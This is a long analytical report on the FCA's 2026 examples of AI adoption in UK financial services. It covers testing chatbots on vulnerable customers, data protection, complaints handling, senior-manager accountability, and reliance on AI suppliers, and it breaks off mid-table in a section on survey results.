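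Technical teams often compare a model with the people who did the job before, but respondents did not know whether matching those people was enough. One firm said colleagues expected AI to be perfect or nearly perfect, even when it did better than a person could reasonably manage. Others said that, without clear guidelines on validation, firms left the decision to internal committees, which could focus too much on the worst case.

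Even a carefully validated model can behave differently once it is in use. One cause is data drift, where the data a model receives gradually becomes less like the data it was trained on. For example, a credit model trained while interest rates were near zero might misjudge borrowers after rates rise. Some respondents also wanted firms to track drift in outcomes by monitoring who gets accepted, refused or flagged, which is close to what the Consumer Duty already requires.

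Respondents also said that firms have trouble getting enough good data to test with. The data has to represent the people the system will affect, and firms have to use it in line with data protection law and customers' consent. Several respondents suggested that the FCA do more with synthetic data, which would ease the shortage and protect privacy. Synthetic data would not remove the need for live tests, for the same reasons that limit the Sandbox. Some respondents also suggested involving consumers in testing, which could uncover problems that neither the firm nor its supplier had thought to look for.

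### The figure of "more than 200" firms

Law360's report of lawyers' warnings puts the number of companies with AI failings at more than 200, the largest figure in the coverage of the examples. If this is right, the FCA has found a problem across much of the industry. But the figure could also refer to firms that the FCA consulted or reviewed, some of which did well.

The FCA published a similar number months before the examples appeared. On its *AI* web page for firms, in a copy stored in May 2026, it said that its AI testing and machine learning services had helped over 200 firms. Getting help from the FCA is very different from failing an inspection. No source connects this number with Law360's, and the similarity may be a coincidence.

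There are other reasons to doubt that the FCA found failings at more than 200 firms. It would have had to review at least that many, and probably more, but its review of sanctions controls, published in May 2026, covered just over 150 firms, and its survey on product design covered 38. Publications of this kind also include good practice, so a count of the firms behind one would normally include some that the FCA thought had done well. No known FCA statement supports the claim, and the number more likely refers to firms the FCA dealt with in some way, although that is a guess.

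Even a confirmed count of failing firms would mean little without the number of firms examined. If the FCA had reviewed 250 firms and found failings at 200, the failure rate would be 80%, which would suggest a crisis. Those 200 firms would also be 0.5% of the roughly 40,000 the FCA regulates, but that percentage would be almost no guide to how common failings are, because the FCA would not have checked most of the 40,000 and many may hardly use AI.

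### What the examples can and cannot prove

An example of good practice shows that at least one firm has managed it, which can help when other firms say it is impossible or too expensive. An example of poor practice shows that a risk is real. Neither shows how common the practice is, so five examples of firms failing to test for bias would not show that most firms fail to.

The AI Lab is especially unsuitable for estimating how common a practice is, because its participants volunteered and the FCA then chose among them. A firm with a badly run system is unlikely to invite its regulator to watch. The FCA also considered how varied and representative the proposed uses were when it decided how many firms to accept. This variety helps it learn about many kinds of AI, but it doesn't make the group of 15 a random sample. The FCA told applicants that they would have a chance to shape best practice,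 among other benefits, and large banks hold several of the places, which adds to the risk that smaller firms will copy them.

The three sources also overlap. NatWest and Palindrome responded to the proposal for Live Testing and later took part in it, and the savings company Chip both responded to the proposal and joined the Sandbox. If a practice appears in both a consultation response and the AI Lab, the FCA may have heard about it twice from the same firm.

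FCA reviews of this kind do not normally name the firms they describe, partly because the Financial Services and Markets Act restricts the FCA from disclosing confidential information about firms. The Act does allow it to publish summaries that do not identify anyone. Anonymity also encourages firms to be frank. Some respondents to the Live Testing proposal wanted further protection, including a "safe harbour" for firms that disclosed failures and a separation between the testing service and ordinary supervision.

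Outsiders cannot check an anonymous example or ask the firm whether the practice still works a year later. The FCA also has to leave out details that would identify the firm, which is especially hard with Live Testing because the list of participants is short and public. Those details may be what another firm most needs. For example, a monthly manual review of chatbot conversations might suit a lender with 3,000 customers but be impractical for a bank with ten million.

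To estimate how common a practice is, the FCA would have to choose firms at random and require them to answer. Suppose it picked 100 consumer lenders that use AI in credit decisions and found that 30 had never compared results across groups of customers. It could then say with reasonable confidence that the share among all such lenders was between about 21% and 39%. This would take the FCA and the lenders time, and the estimate would still depend on supervisors judging each case in the same way. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) draws on a regular survey, run with the FCA, that covers firms' use of AI more broadly, but the survey depends on firms describing themselves accurately.

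Some respondents to the Live Testing proposal wanted the FCA to publish anonymised ranges of performance for similar uses of AI, so that a firm could see whether its fraud model was unusually weak. Others proposed that firms submit anonymised data on AI incidents to a shared collection. The performance ranges would help more than a written example with the question about 90% or 95% accuracy, provided firms measured accuracy in the same way. The FCA said it would consider the suggestions.

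### The November 2026 platform

On 19 November, a month after it published the examples, the FCA (2026) announced what it called a "world-first" platform of real-world examples of AI adoption across financial services. It said the platform would help firms identify emerging trends and opportunities.

The FCA already had a smaller collection of this kind. Its AI Spotlight scheme selects projects that show how firms are experimenting with AI and features them in an online showcase that visitors must sign in to read.

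An insurer deciding whether to use AI to read claims documents could look on the platform for others that had tried something similar, and on the October page for how the FCA thinks a firm should test and oversee such a system. The FCA presents the platform as a guide to trends and opportunities, so a firm that copied a use of AI from it would still have to work out whether its own version met the Consumer Duty. The platform is also likely to include more successes than failures, because firms have more reason to publicise a system that works than one they abandoned.

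## What does good treatment of customers look like when AI is used?

EconoTimes' summary of the October page mentions testing an AI system's results across different groups of customers. In Actuarial Post, Cormac Bradley highlighted the importance of controls where AI informs decisions with significant financial consequences for customers. Neither account describes what a particular firm did. The FCA gave examples of specific AI uses in two earlier reviews, but the October page may not repeat them.

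The FCA's *Delivering good outcomes for customers in vulnerable circumstances*, from March 2025, drew on survey answers from 725 firms, closer work with 29 firms on how they monitor outcomes, and research with 1,500 consumers. According to Linklaters, the FCA praised the use of an AI tool that checked call recordings for signs that a customer might be vulnerable. Regulation Tomorrow reports that firms in the FCA's July 2026 review of customer outcomes monitoring used AI to find wording that customers might not understand, to help identify vulnerable customers and to supplement human testing.

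The table sets out these four uses. The harms and the choice of obligation are inferences from how such tools work, not FCA findings.

| What firms used AI for | FCA review | Possible harm | Part of the Consumer Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking call recordings for signs of vulnerability | March 2025 | The tool misses people who describe their problems indirectly, and staff assume it found everyone | Consumer support |
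| Checking letters and messages for confusing wording | July 2026 | The tool approves simple wording that leaves out something important | Consumer understanding |
| Helping to identify vulnerable customers | July 2026 | A wrong flag leads staff to treat a customer as less capable than they are | Consumer support, acting in good faith |
| Supplementing human testing | July 2026 | The tool makes the same mistakes as the system it checks | Monitoring outcomes |

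In all four cases the firm used AI to check its own work or to notice customers who needed help. Using AI to talk to customers or advise them carries more risk, because a mistake reaches the customer directly. The FCA's praise for a tool that analyses call recordings is therefore little help to a bank judging whether its chatbot is good enough.

### Deciding what a good outcome is

The strong firms in the July review defined good outcomes in practical terms, often for each product and each stage of a customer's dealings with the firm. They worked out where customers were most at risk of harm, chose indicators for those risks and concentrated their monitoring there. Weaker firms relied on broad frameworks and could not easily tell whether their figures reflected what customers experienced.

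A vague definition of good treatment causes particular trouble with AI, because developers will improve whatever the firm measures. If a lender says its debt chatbot should "give helpful answers", testers have nothing definite to check. They may instead use a number the call centre already collects, such as the share of conversations that end without a member of staff getting involved. That share rises both when the chatbot solves a customer's problem and when the customer gives up.

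The lender could instead decide that any borrower who reports a loss of income must hear about reduced payments in the same conversation, and must reach a person within ten minutes of asking for one. It can check the first from transcripts and the second from call records. It should also set these standards before launch, because a team under pressure to show success could later choose measures on which the chatbot happens to do well.

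### Testing on different groups of customers

Many firms had little practice at this kind of testing before they adopted AI. Deloitte reports that, in the 2025 review, only 29% of firms had tested how their products or services affected vulnerable customers, and only 54% trained staff outside customer-facing roles, such as product designers, to understand vulnerability. The survey covered products of every kind, and firms may have improved since.

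An AI system can serve one group of customers worse than others because its training data included few people like them. The law firm WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026) lists outdated or unrepresentative data among the causes of enforcement risk, and says the FCA treats data quality as a conduct issue as well as a technical one. For example, a bank might train a chatbot on conversations from its app. The data would include few customers who struggle with apps and usually telephone, so the chatbot might misunderstand them if the bank later closed its phone line and they had to use the chatbot instead.

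Testers can look for such problems by changing one detail of a question and comparing the answers. For example, they could ask about a missed payment in standard English, then with spelling mistakes, then with a mention of a recent bereavement. The first two answers should have the same content, but the third should differ because the customer may need extra help. The accountancy firm PwC also advises firms to check whether personalisation could exclude or disadvantage some groups. For instance, an insurer that shows its cheapest policy only to people who browse quickly might hide it from customers with poor eyesight.

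Deciding which differences are unfair is harder. Even a perfectly accurate lending model will approve a smaller share of applicants from a lower-income group, and refusal may be the best outcome for someone who could not repay. A lender could compare how often each group gets a wrong decision, but it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. The FCA's 2021 guidance says vulnerable customers should experience outcomes as good as those of other customers, which does not mean identical approval rates. A lender therefore has to choose what to compare between groups and be able to defend that choice.

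### Finding out who is vulnerable

A firm cannot compare outcomes for vulnerable customers if it does not know who they are. Asthana and Lovegrove, in *Vulnerable customers*, cite the FCA's finding that 58% of vulnerable customers do not tell financial firms about their circumstances. They also report that 44% of vulnerable customers have had a negative experience with a firm, compared with 33% of customers generally.

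AI tools can find some of the customers who don't tell their firm they need help. UK Finance, the banking trade body, describes firms using speech analytics and tracking customers' behaviour to do this. A speech tool usually turns a call into text, then searches it for phrases such as "since my husband died" or for less direct signs of confusion or distress. A behavioural tool looks for changes in how someone uses an account, such as missed bills or a sudden run of gambling payments.

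Tools that screen conversations for vulnerable customers make many mistakes even when they are fairly accurate, because most customers are not vulnerable in a way that affects the conversation. Suppose a tool screens 10,000 conversations, 1,000 of them with vulnerable customers. If it catches 80% of those customers and wrongly flags 10% of the others, it will correctly flag 800 people, wrongly flag 900 and miss 200.

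Whether that is acceptable depends on what the bank does after flagging someone. The 900 people flagged by mistake lose very little if an employee asks whether they would like more time or a different way to pay, but the bank harms hundreds of people if it automatically lowers their credit limits based on a guess. Flags also go out of date as people recover or find work, so a bank needs a way to remove them.

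### Privacy and automated decisions

Detecting vulnerability can help customers, but it requires collecting sensitive facts about them. Someone who calls about a late fee and mentions her depression may be glad the employee was kind, but may not expect software to search the recording and add a marker to her file. If customers come to fear this, even fewer will talk openly.

UK data protection law gives health information extra protection, so a firm can use it only if it meets a specific legal condition. One is explicit consent, but a customer in distress may not be in a good position to give it. The Data Protection Act 2018 has another, for protecting the finances of adults who are less able to protect themselves because of illness, injury or disability. It applies only if the use is necessary and in the substantial public interest, and the firm has a good reason for not getting consent.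 Redundancy is not health information, so a firm can record it under the ordinary rules, which require it to have a lawful reason and keep no more than it needs.

A firm can reduce the intrusion by recording what the customer needs instead of why. A note such as "Prefers phone calls and needs extra time" lets staff help without revealing a diagnosis. The firm can also keep these notes from its marketing and pricing teams. Keeping them out of lending decisions is harder. A bank that knows a customer has lost his job cannot sensibly ignore that when he applies for a loan, even though he mentioned it to get help with an existing debt.

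The law on automated decisions changed recently. GLACIS (2026), a guide from a software vendor, gives 5 February 2026 as the date when the relevant part of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 took effect. The Act covers decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone and involve no meaningful human input. Refusing a loan automatically would normally count. Firms used to need the person's explicit consent, a contract that made the automated decision necessary, or specific legal authority. They can now rely on a wider range of lawful grounds, but they must:

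- give the person information about the decision
- let them make representations about it
- let them get a human to intervene
- let them contest it.

Tighter limits still apply if the decision uses health information or other sensitive data. A lender that uses health-related vulnerability markers in an automatic credit decision could therefore face stricter conditions than one that uses only income and repayment history. In *Regulating AI*, Tisbury describes plans for the FCA and the Information Commissioner's Office to jointly develop a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

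### Telling customers and handing over to a person

The FCA Handbook has no general rule that firms must tell customers whenever they use AI. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious. The UK's Consumer Duty can have a similar effect, because it requires firms to help customers make properly informed decisions. For example, a customer may rely too much on an answer about her pension if she thinks a qualified adviser wrote it.

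Participants in the FCA's AI Sprint discussed telling customers how firms use AI models. The FCA returned to the subject in a November 2026 statement on AI agents, which warned firms to communicate transparently (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA emphasises 'consumer transparency' in AI expectations*). A useful notice would appear at the start of a conversation, before the customer shares anything private, and would explain how to reach a person. But a notice does not excuse a bad answer, because most people cannot tell whether a chatbot has left out an option they have never heard of.

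Handing customers over to a person at the right moment protects them better. Linklaters warns that automation can remove the more nuanced help that staff offer, and notes that the FCA has found that tailored responses benefit vulnerable customers. A chatbot can transfer a customer who asks for a person, mentions a subject such as bereavement or fraud, or asks the same question three times. Transferring customers who mention these subjects is useful because distressed customers may not think to ask for a person.

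Each extra reason for transferring customers to staff also lengthens the queue for everyone else. If the bank transferred all 1,700 people flagged by the hypothetical detection tool, at 15 minutes each, the calls would take 425 hours, or about three full-time employees for a month. The bank should also pass on the transcript, so that a widow does not have to explain her husband's death twice. It should count how many people hang up before anyone answers.

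### What the FCA calls weak monitoring

The 2025 and 2026 reviews found similar weaknesses. Insurance Age's *FCA finds ineffective monitoring of outcomes for vulnerable customers* reports that most firms in the 2025 monitoring work could not show that they effectively monitored and acted on vulnerable customers' outcomes. Some did not know what a good result would look like, and firms failed to escalate problems or make needed changes. The reviews may have covered different firms, so comparing them reveals little about whether the industry improved. Together, they suggest that many firms are adding AI to monitoring that was already poor.

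Many firms in the July review relied on lagging indicators, such as complaints, which change only after customers have suffered harm. A bank might receive its first complaint about a chatbot's debt advice months after the conversation, when the borrower learns from a charity that she could have paid less. An earlier sign would be a rise in the number of borrowers who mention hardship and then leave without an answer. The better firms used their data to find foreseeable harm early. Some analysed rejected applications to see whether a product was reaching its intended customers, a check that would also suit an AI lending model.

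The FCA also found that firms often had poor evidence for their thresholds, the levels at which a figure triggers action. For example, a bank might investigate its chatbot only if accuracy falls below 90%, because 90% is a round number. A threshold based on how much mistakes harm customers would be stricter for answers about missed mortgage payments than for answers about branch opening hours.

Other firms could not show how their figures had influenced decisions, and often failed to test whether their fixes had worked. Skipping those tests is especially risky with a language model, because new instructions that correct one kind of answer can make another kind worse. Strong firms kept a log of actions, gave each one an owner and followed it until the problem was solved. They also collected information from brokers and outside providers, which a bank would have to do if it bought its chatbot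 from another company.

### A chatbot that scores 95%

A high average score can hide poor results for vulnerable customers. In an invented example, a bank's chatbot handles 10,000 cases in a month, and reviewers later establish whether it dealt with each one correctly. It is right in 97% of the 9,000 ordinary cases but only 77% of the 1,000 cases with vulnerable customers. Overall, it is right in 9,500 cases, and the bank's managers are satisfied with the score of 95%.

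Of the chatbot's 500 mistakes, 230 (46%) affected vulnerable customers, who accounted for 10% of the cases. They were nearly eight times as likely as other customers to get a wrong answer.

The obvious remedy is to report the two groups separately, but the bank's records may not allow it. Suppose 58% of the vulnerable customers have not told the bank about their circumstances, in line with the FCA's finding. Suppose also that the chatbot does well with those who have, because the bank has given it their details, and badly with the rest.

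| Customers | Cases | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not vulnerable | 9,000 | 8,730 | 270 | 97% |
| Vulnerable, and the bank knows | 420 | 399 | 21 | 95% |
| Vulnerable, but the bank does not know | 580 | 371 | 209 | 64% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,500 | 500 | 95% |

The bank can compare only the 420 customers it has recorded as vulnerable with the other 9,580. When it splits its results this way, as a supervisor might ask it to, it finds that the chatbot was right in 95% of cases in both groups.

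It could find the problem by having people read the conversations. A random sample of 200 would include about 20 with vulnerable customers. If the chatbot had handled 15 of those correctly, its true success rate for vulnerable customers could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 89%. That would be enough to suggest a problem, but too imprecise to show later whether a fix had worked. With 200 vulnerable customers, the range would narrow to roughly 71% to 82%, but reviewers would have to read about 2,000 randomly chosen conversations to find that many.

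A detection tool like the one described earlier could reduce the work. Nearly half of the people that tool flagged were vulnerable, so reviewers would need to read only about 425 flagged conversations to find 200 with vulnerable customers. But the tool might mostly pick out customers who describe their difficulties plainly, and the chatbot may also serve those customers better, so the bank would still need a random sample of unflagged conversations.

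Once the bank knows about the gap, it should first stop adding to the harm, for instance by sending conversations about debt, illness or bereavement to staff. It then needs to review the 230 wrong answers, because some will be trivial but others may have led a borrower to miss out on lower payments. Where the bank's failings have caused customers foreseeable harm, the Duty requires it to put things right, including with compensation where appropriate, so it needs to check previous months as well.

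After changing the chatbot, the bank should test it on new cases, because it can pass the cases used to fix it and still fail on similar ones. The bank should also check that the 97% for other customers has not fallen. According to GLACIS, the FCA intends to intervene over "egregious failures that are not dealt with", so a bank that found and closed the gap itself, and can show how, would be in a much better position than one that learned of it from a supervisor.

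The bank could object that its staff are no better. If call-centre employees were right in only 70% of such cases, turning off the chatbot would leave vulnerable customers worse off. That would justify keeping it while the bank improved both services, but not leaving it at 77%. To make this argument, the bank would need to have measured its staff in the same way, which it may never have done.

### Complaints

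Complaints can reveal problems that a bank's own tests missed, but a chatbot can prevent the bank from recognising complaints. Under FCA rules, a complaint can be any expression of dissatisfaction, spoken or written and justified or not, if the customer alleges financial loss, material distress or material inconvenience. The customer does not have to call it a complaint. If someone types that the bank has charged him twice and he can't buy food, and the chatbot replies with instructions for downloading a statement, the bank may have failed to recognise a complaint. It would then miss its deadline for a final response, usually eight weeks, and its complaint figures would look better than they should.

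Firms must investigate complaints competently, diligently and impartially. AI can help by sorting letters and summarising long files. It is poorly suited to reviewing its own decisions, because a model that misread a customer's income when it refused her a loan may misread it again when it reviews the refusal. An employee who looks at the original payslips is more likely to find the mistake. Firms also have to look for common causes behind complaints, so a bank that receives ten complaints about the same chatbot answer should check everyone who received that answer, including those who never complained.

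According to GLACIS, a separate right to complain to an organisation about how it uses personal data starts on 19 June 2026. The organisation must acknowledge such a complaint within 30 days. A customer who writes that the bank's software "listened to my call and decided I was ill, and now I can't get a loan" may be making both kinds of complaint at once. The bank would have to answer the complaint about its use of her health information under data protection law, and the complaint about the loan refusal under the FCA's complaints rules.

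## Who is accountable for an AI system inside a firm?

The FCA considers a firm's existing senior managers accountable for its AI. In March 2026 Sheldon Mills, who led the Mills Review, said that humans would still need to be accountable as firms used more AI, and that every regulated firm should have a strategy for governing it (Hersey and Gerace, *UK finance firms face AI standards gap but need governance plans*, 2026). In November the FCA repeated that senior managers are accountable when firms use AI agents (Professional Adviser, *FCA warning on agentic AI*, 2026). These statements don't settle which manager is accountable for a particular system, or what that manager needs to have done.

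### What the FCA found

Public accounts only outline the governance part of the October publication. The most specific is a media alert that Wraight (2026) reproduced in *Data Quality for AI Governance* the day after the FCA published. According to the alert, governance is lagging behind the use of AI, and the FCA found weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring. The alert was publicity for an industry comment, and publicists tend to lead with the worst findings. Its themes are probably right, though, because Cormac Bradley's reaction in Actuarial Post also stressed clear accountability and proper controls. Neither account describes an individual firm's arrangements, good or bad.

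The three weaknesses can combine, as in this invented example. An insurer's marketing team buys an AI tool to write renewal letters, the technology team installs it, and the compliance team approves a sample letter. Six months later, the tool starts leaving out the sentence, required by FCA rules, that tells customers they can shop around. Each team assumes that another is checking the letters, and nobody notices the omission until a customer complains.

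### Which senior manager answers for AI

No rule makes a particular senior manager responsible for AI. According to Foot Anstey's *What FCA wants to see from advisers using AI*, the FCA has consulted on creating a prescribed responsibility for it, a duty that firms must allocate to a named senior manager. The other options were to add AI to existing managers' statements of responsibilities, or to write guidance on what "reasonable steps" means for AI. FD Capital's *AI, Accountability and SM&CR for Finance Leaders* says the industry objected to a dedicated AI role because it considered existing arrangements sufficient, and the regulators agreed. The managers who already run the areas that use AI are therefore accountable for it.

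Addleshaw Goddard expects AI governance in banks and the largest FCA-only firms to fall to the chief operations function, which usually covers technology, and the chief risk function. Most FCA-only firms have neither role, because the regime requires them to have fewer senior positions. At a broker with ten staff, the chief executive will usually be accountable for AI.

This arrangement stops a head of lending from blaming a bad credit model on a separate head of AI. But it can leave gaps in accountability between departments. The head of lending may say that the technology team built the model, and the technology team may say that it worked as designed. A firm can prevent this by naming one owner for each system, even if no one owns AI as a whole, and by making sure the owners' responsibilities match the statements it gives the regulator.

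### The controls, from inventory to shutdown

Banks have more definite guidance to start from than other firms. The PRA's principles on model risk, in effect since May 2024, cover identifying and classifying models, governing them, developing and using them, validating them independently, and limiting the harm they can cause. The principles apply to banks and building societies that use their own models to calculate capital. Addleshaw Goddard points out that the FCA has no equivalent for the firms it alone regulates, although it expects similar rigour from them. A consumer lender that the PRA doesn't regulate can still use a scaled-down version of the banks' methods.

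The first control is an inventory, because a firm cannot govern a system it does not know about. Ropes & Gray advises firms to record where and how they use AI, who is accountable for each system, whether it supports an important business service, and whether it comes from a supplier. Firms are most likely to omit tools that staff have started using on their own and AI features added in updates to existing software. The inventory should list uses as well as models, since one language model might both summarise meetings and draft replies to complaints.

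The firm then rates each use by the harm it could do. The rating should reflect how many people a mistake would affect, how badly, how soon anyone would notice, and whether the firm could fix it. The meeting summaries might need only a short form, while the complaint replies would need proper testing. Someone other than the owner should confirm the rating, because an owner in a hurry has a reason to choose a low one.

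The owner of an AI system needs enough authority to delay its launch or pay for a fix, so a junior data scientist without that authority is the wrong choice, however well they understand the model.

Before launch, the owner seeks approval to use the system for a stated purpose and group of customers, and submits the test results and known weaknesses with the request. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the PRA told 21 firms at two meetings in October 2025 to document their appetite for AI risk, meaning how much risk they will accept, before they deploy a system. Setting the limit first makes it harder to loosen later. A lender that would have tolerated wrongful refusals in only 2% of cases may accept 4% if it sets the limit after spending £3 million on the model.

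Independent challenge means that someone who did not build the system, and whose bonus does not depend on launching it, tries to show that it fails. For AI models, the PRA expects this challenge to cover bias, fairness and the transparency of the data as well as accuracy. A firm can check whether the challenge is real by counting how often it has led to changes. If the reviewers have approved 40 in a row without imposing any conditions, they may not be testing the systems thoroughly.

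The firm should also keep records that let it reconstruct a decision: the model version, the inputs, the output, and any action staff then took. Ropes & Gray recommends an evidence pack for supervisors that includes approvals, committee minutes, test results and logs of fixes. The minutes are much more useful if they record who objected and why the owner went ahead anyway.

An approval should expire on a fixed date, and events such as a new version of the model, a new type of customer or a jump in complaints should trigger an earlier review. Kennedys' *Deploying AI in financial services in the UK* also advises firms to define escalation routes, so that an employee who spots a problem knows whom to tell.

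Finally, someone needs the power to stop the system without waiting for the next committee meeting, and a fallback to use in its place. If a lender cannot process applications without its model, its managers will hesitate to switch the model off even when they have good reason to.

### When human review is a real control

Human review makes an AI system safe only if the reviewer could realistically reach a different decision. Firms often describe a system as safe because a person makes the final decision, but a reviewer who works from the same summary as the model, has 90 seconds per case and must justify every disagreement in writing will mostly agree with it. The tendency to defer to a machine's suggestion, which psychologists call automation bias, affects experts as well as beginners.

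The number of decisions that reviewers overturn is a poor measure of how well they are doing. Suppose a lender's model makes 2,000 recommendations a month, and a thorough check of every file would find 100 of them wrong. Reviewers overturn 40, but only 30 of those were wrong. They have corrected 30 errors and introduced 10 new ones, which leaves 80 wrong decisions and reduces the error rate only from 5% to 4%.

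A better test is to add cases with known mistakes to the reviewers' queue. If reviewers catch 15 out of 50, their true detection rate is probably between 19% and 44%, and the firm should not rely on them as its main protection. The firm could give them the original documents, more time, or the power to approve a loan without asking permission. It could also have them record their own view before they see the model's, although this takes longer and reduces the savings that justified the model.

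For some systems, it is impractical for people to review each decision. A bank that screens card payments for fraud has a fraction of a second to decide. It would do better to limit what the system can do on its own, for instance by letting it pause a payment but not close an account, and to have people check a sample of its decisions afterwards.

Weak review also has legal consequences. The data protection safeguards for automated decisions apply when no human is meaningfully involved, so a lender whose staff approve whatever the system recommends may owe applicants those safeguards without realising it. Ropes & Gray treats human review as one of the safeguards, which makes sense only if the reviewer can change the result.

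### One refused loan

Firms should expect closer scrutiny where AI influences who is eligible for a product or for redress, according to JD Supra's *FCA Studying Impact of AI On Financial Services*. Many people can have a part in one such decision. Suppose a self-employed decorator applies to a mid-sized lender for £6,000. Over the past six months he has earned £500, £6,000, £1,000, £7,000, £1,500 and £2,000, an average of £3,000 a month. The lender's model uses the median instead, because one unusual deposit cannot distort it. His median is £1,750, and the model recommends refusing him.

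| Stage | What happened | Who should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The lender chose median income as its measure and opened the loan to self-employed people | Executive in charge of lending |
| Building | The data team trained the model on past loans, only 3% of them to self-employed people | Executive in charge of technology |
| Independent challenge | The risk team spotted the 3% and asked for a person to review every refusal of a self-employed applicant | Chief risk officer |
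| Approval | The lending executive accepted that condition and launched the model | Executive in charge of lending |
| Human review | An underwriter saw the figure of £1,750 but no bank statements, and agreed with the model | Head of underwriting, who reports to the lending executive |
| Refusal | The letter gave "affordability" as the reason | Executive in charge of lending |
| Complaint | A complaints handler opened the bank statements, worked out the average and upheld the complaint | Senior person who oversees complaints |

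The median was a reasonable choice for people on a salary, and the risk team found the weakness before launch. The lender's protection failed at review because nobody gave the underwriters the documents they needed. The lending executive has the most to explain, because they accepted a condition that depended on human review and ran the department that carried it out. If they had asked after a month how many refusals the underwriters had reversed, and on what evidence, they might have found the problem before the decorator did.

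The chief risk officer is in a stronger position, but could still be asked whether anyone checked that the condition worked. The technology executive could fairly say that the team built what lending asked for, provided the team had told lending about the 3%.

The refusal letter was a separate failure, because the reason it gave, "affordability", didn't tell the decorator that the lender had misjudged his income. With a clearer letter, he could have sent his tax return and avoided a complaint. Addleshaw Goddard says a bank should ask whether it can explain to customers why it declined them.

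The FCA's ordinary complaints rules cover decisions made with AI, as Bird & Bird noted in 2024, and they require firms to give a senior individual oversight of complaint handling. Even after the decorator gets an apology, that person still needs to tell the lending executive about the median, so that the lender can look again at the other self-employed people it refused.

### Reasonable steps when nobody can fully explain the model

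The FCA says it judges whether a manager such as the lending executive took reasonable steps by looking at the circumstances at the time, without hindsight. In its guidance on the conduct rules, it accepts that a senior manager will not be an expert in every part of a complex business, but expects them to understand the business well enough to grasp the risks. The failings it lists include accepting implausible explanations without testing them and not getting an independent expert opinion where one is appropriate. The FCA wrote this with traders and loan books in mind, but it applies quite well to AI. For example, a manager who is told that a model is 99% accurate should ask which customers that figure is based on and who measured it.

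Some lawyers take a stricter view of the requirement to understand AI. Regulation Tomorrow warned in July 2025 that a firm could breach the FCA's principles on skill, care and diligence and on management and control if it does not understand how its models make decisions or does not monitor their outputs. Taken literally, the warning about understanding would rule out large language models, because even their developers cannot fully explain a given answer. It would also affect much of the industry. Latham & Watkins' *Regulators Publish Third UK Financial Services Artificial Intelligence Survey* reports that many firms told the regulators in 2024 that they only partly understood their AI.

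A more workable reading is that the manager must understand how the system behaves, even if nobody can trace its reasoning. They should know what it is for, what information it uses, which customers it serves worst and what happens when it is wrong. Testers can find out most of this without seeing inside the model.

Choosing the model is also one of the steps a manager may have to defend. Suppose a simple scoring formula gets 91% of loan decisions right and a complex model gets 92%. On 20,000 applications, the complex model makes 200 fewer mistakes, but the lender can explain every refusal based on the formula. A manager could reasonably choose either, though choosing the complex model without asking how the formula compared would be much harder to defend.

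Frequently updated models cause a different problem, because an approval applies to the version that the firm tested. A sensible firm runs a fixed set of test cases on each new version and requires fresh approval if the results change too much. It should compare each version with the one it originally approved as well as with the previous one. If monthly updates each lower the approval rate for applicants over 60 by 0.4 percentage points, no single update will exceed a one-point limit, but after a year the rate will have fallen by 4.8 points.

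Managers worried about personal liability may collect paperwork to protect themselves. But a 60-page validation report is weak evidence that a manager took reasonable steps if the manager never read its page on self-employed borrowers. A short email in which the manager asked about that page, kept with the reply and a record of what the manager then did, would be better evidence. Asking and acting on the answer would also do more for the borrowers.

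### Rundle's criticism

David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, thinks the FCA's findings do little to clarify what the regulator expects. Investment Week published his criticism on 18 November (*BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, 2026), under a headline about a gap in senior managers' accountability. If he is right, the FCA did not achieve the aim Henrike Mueller set in June, which was to answer firms' most urgent questions.

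Rundle has a good case about the position of individual managers. The lending executive in the example would want to know how much testing is needed before launch, and whether asking about the underwriters once a month would have been enough. The examples cannot settle either question, so the Treasury Committee's question about assurance still has no definite answer.

LawFuel's briefing from Latham & Watkins is more positive. It advises firms to check each use of AI against the good and poor practices, which assumes the examples are specific enough for that. They probably do clarify how a firm should organise itself. Because the FCA has named unclear accountability as a weakness, a firm would struggle to defend having no owner for its chatbot as a mere preference. Bradley's description of the findings as a "timely reminder" is weaker praise than it sounds, since it implies that firms already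 knew them.

Firms asked for some of this vagueness. At Bank of England discussions, many participants saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI and preferred supervisors to share examples of good practice they had seen, according to QA Financial's *BoE sharpens focus on AI governance and testing in financial services*. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, consulted in June on 12 "sound practices" to help senior managers adopt AI, according to Investment Week's *FSB outlines guidelines for AI adoption by financial institutions* (2026). These practices are meant for many countries, so a British lending executive is unlikely to learn from them how much testing is enough.

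Rundle is therefore right about the standard for individuals, and Latham & Watkins is right about the arrangements firms need. The FCA could narrow the gap without writing a rule. Its 2019 guidance on statements of responsibilities includes examples of good and poor drafting. The FCA could do the same for assurance by describing two managers who approved similar credit models, only one of whom took reasonable steps, and explaining what they did differently.

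## What should firms do about AI suppliers and system failures?

Managers may have to depend on another company to answer their questions about an AI system. In its October publication, the FCA warned of a risk of "overreliance" on AI providers, as O'Hanlon reported the next day. Most news coverage included little else from the section on operational resilience, which is a firm's ability to withstand and recover from disruption.

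Two other FCA publications, neither mainly about AI, give an idea of what the regulator looks for. One reviews the resilience rules a year after firms had to comply in full. According to FIN, it sets out good practice and areas for improvement in mapping resources, testing scenarios, managing vulnerabilities and planning communications. The other summarises talks with a group of firms on cyber security. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA cyber coordination group insights 2025* reports that members stressed mapping key staff, technology and third-party services, and testing recovery at scale in severe but plausible scenarios. *AI in asset management* (2026), by the accountancy firm Buzzacott, gives similar advice on AI, telling asset managers to map their cloud, model and data suppliers and include AI in their resilience tests.

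"Overreliance" could mean that a firm cannot operate without its supplier, or that it takes the supplier's word for how well the system works. The regulators' survey suggests that both are common.

### The Bank of England and FCA survey

The Bank of England and the FCA published the fourth edition of their survey of AI in UK finance in 2026. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) compares the survey's results with those of 2024. High-materiality systems are those that firms rate as most important.

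| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all AI systems that came from third parties | 33% | 39% |
| Share of high-materiality systems that came from third parties | 35% | 53% |
| Share of all AI systems rated high materiality | 16% | About 7% |

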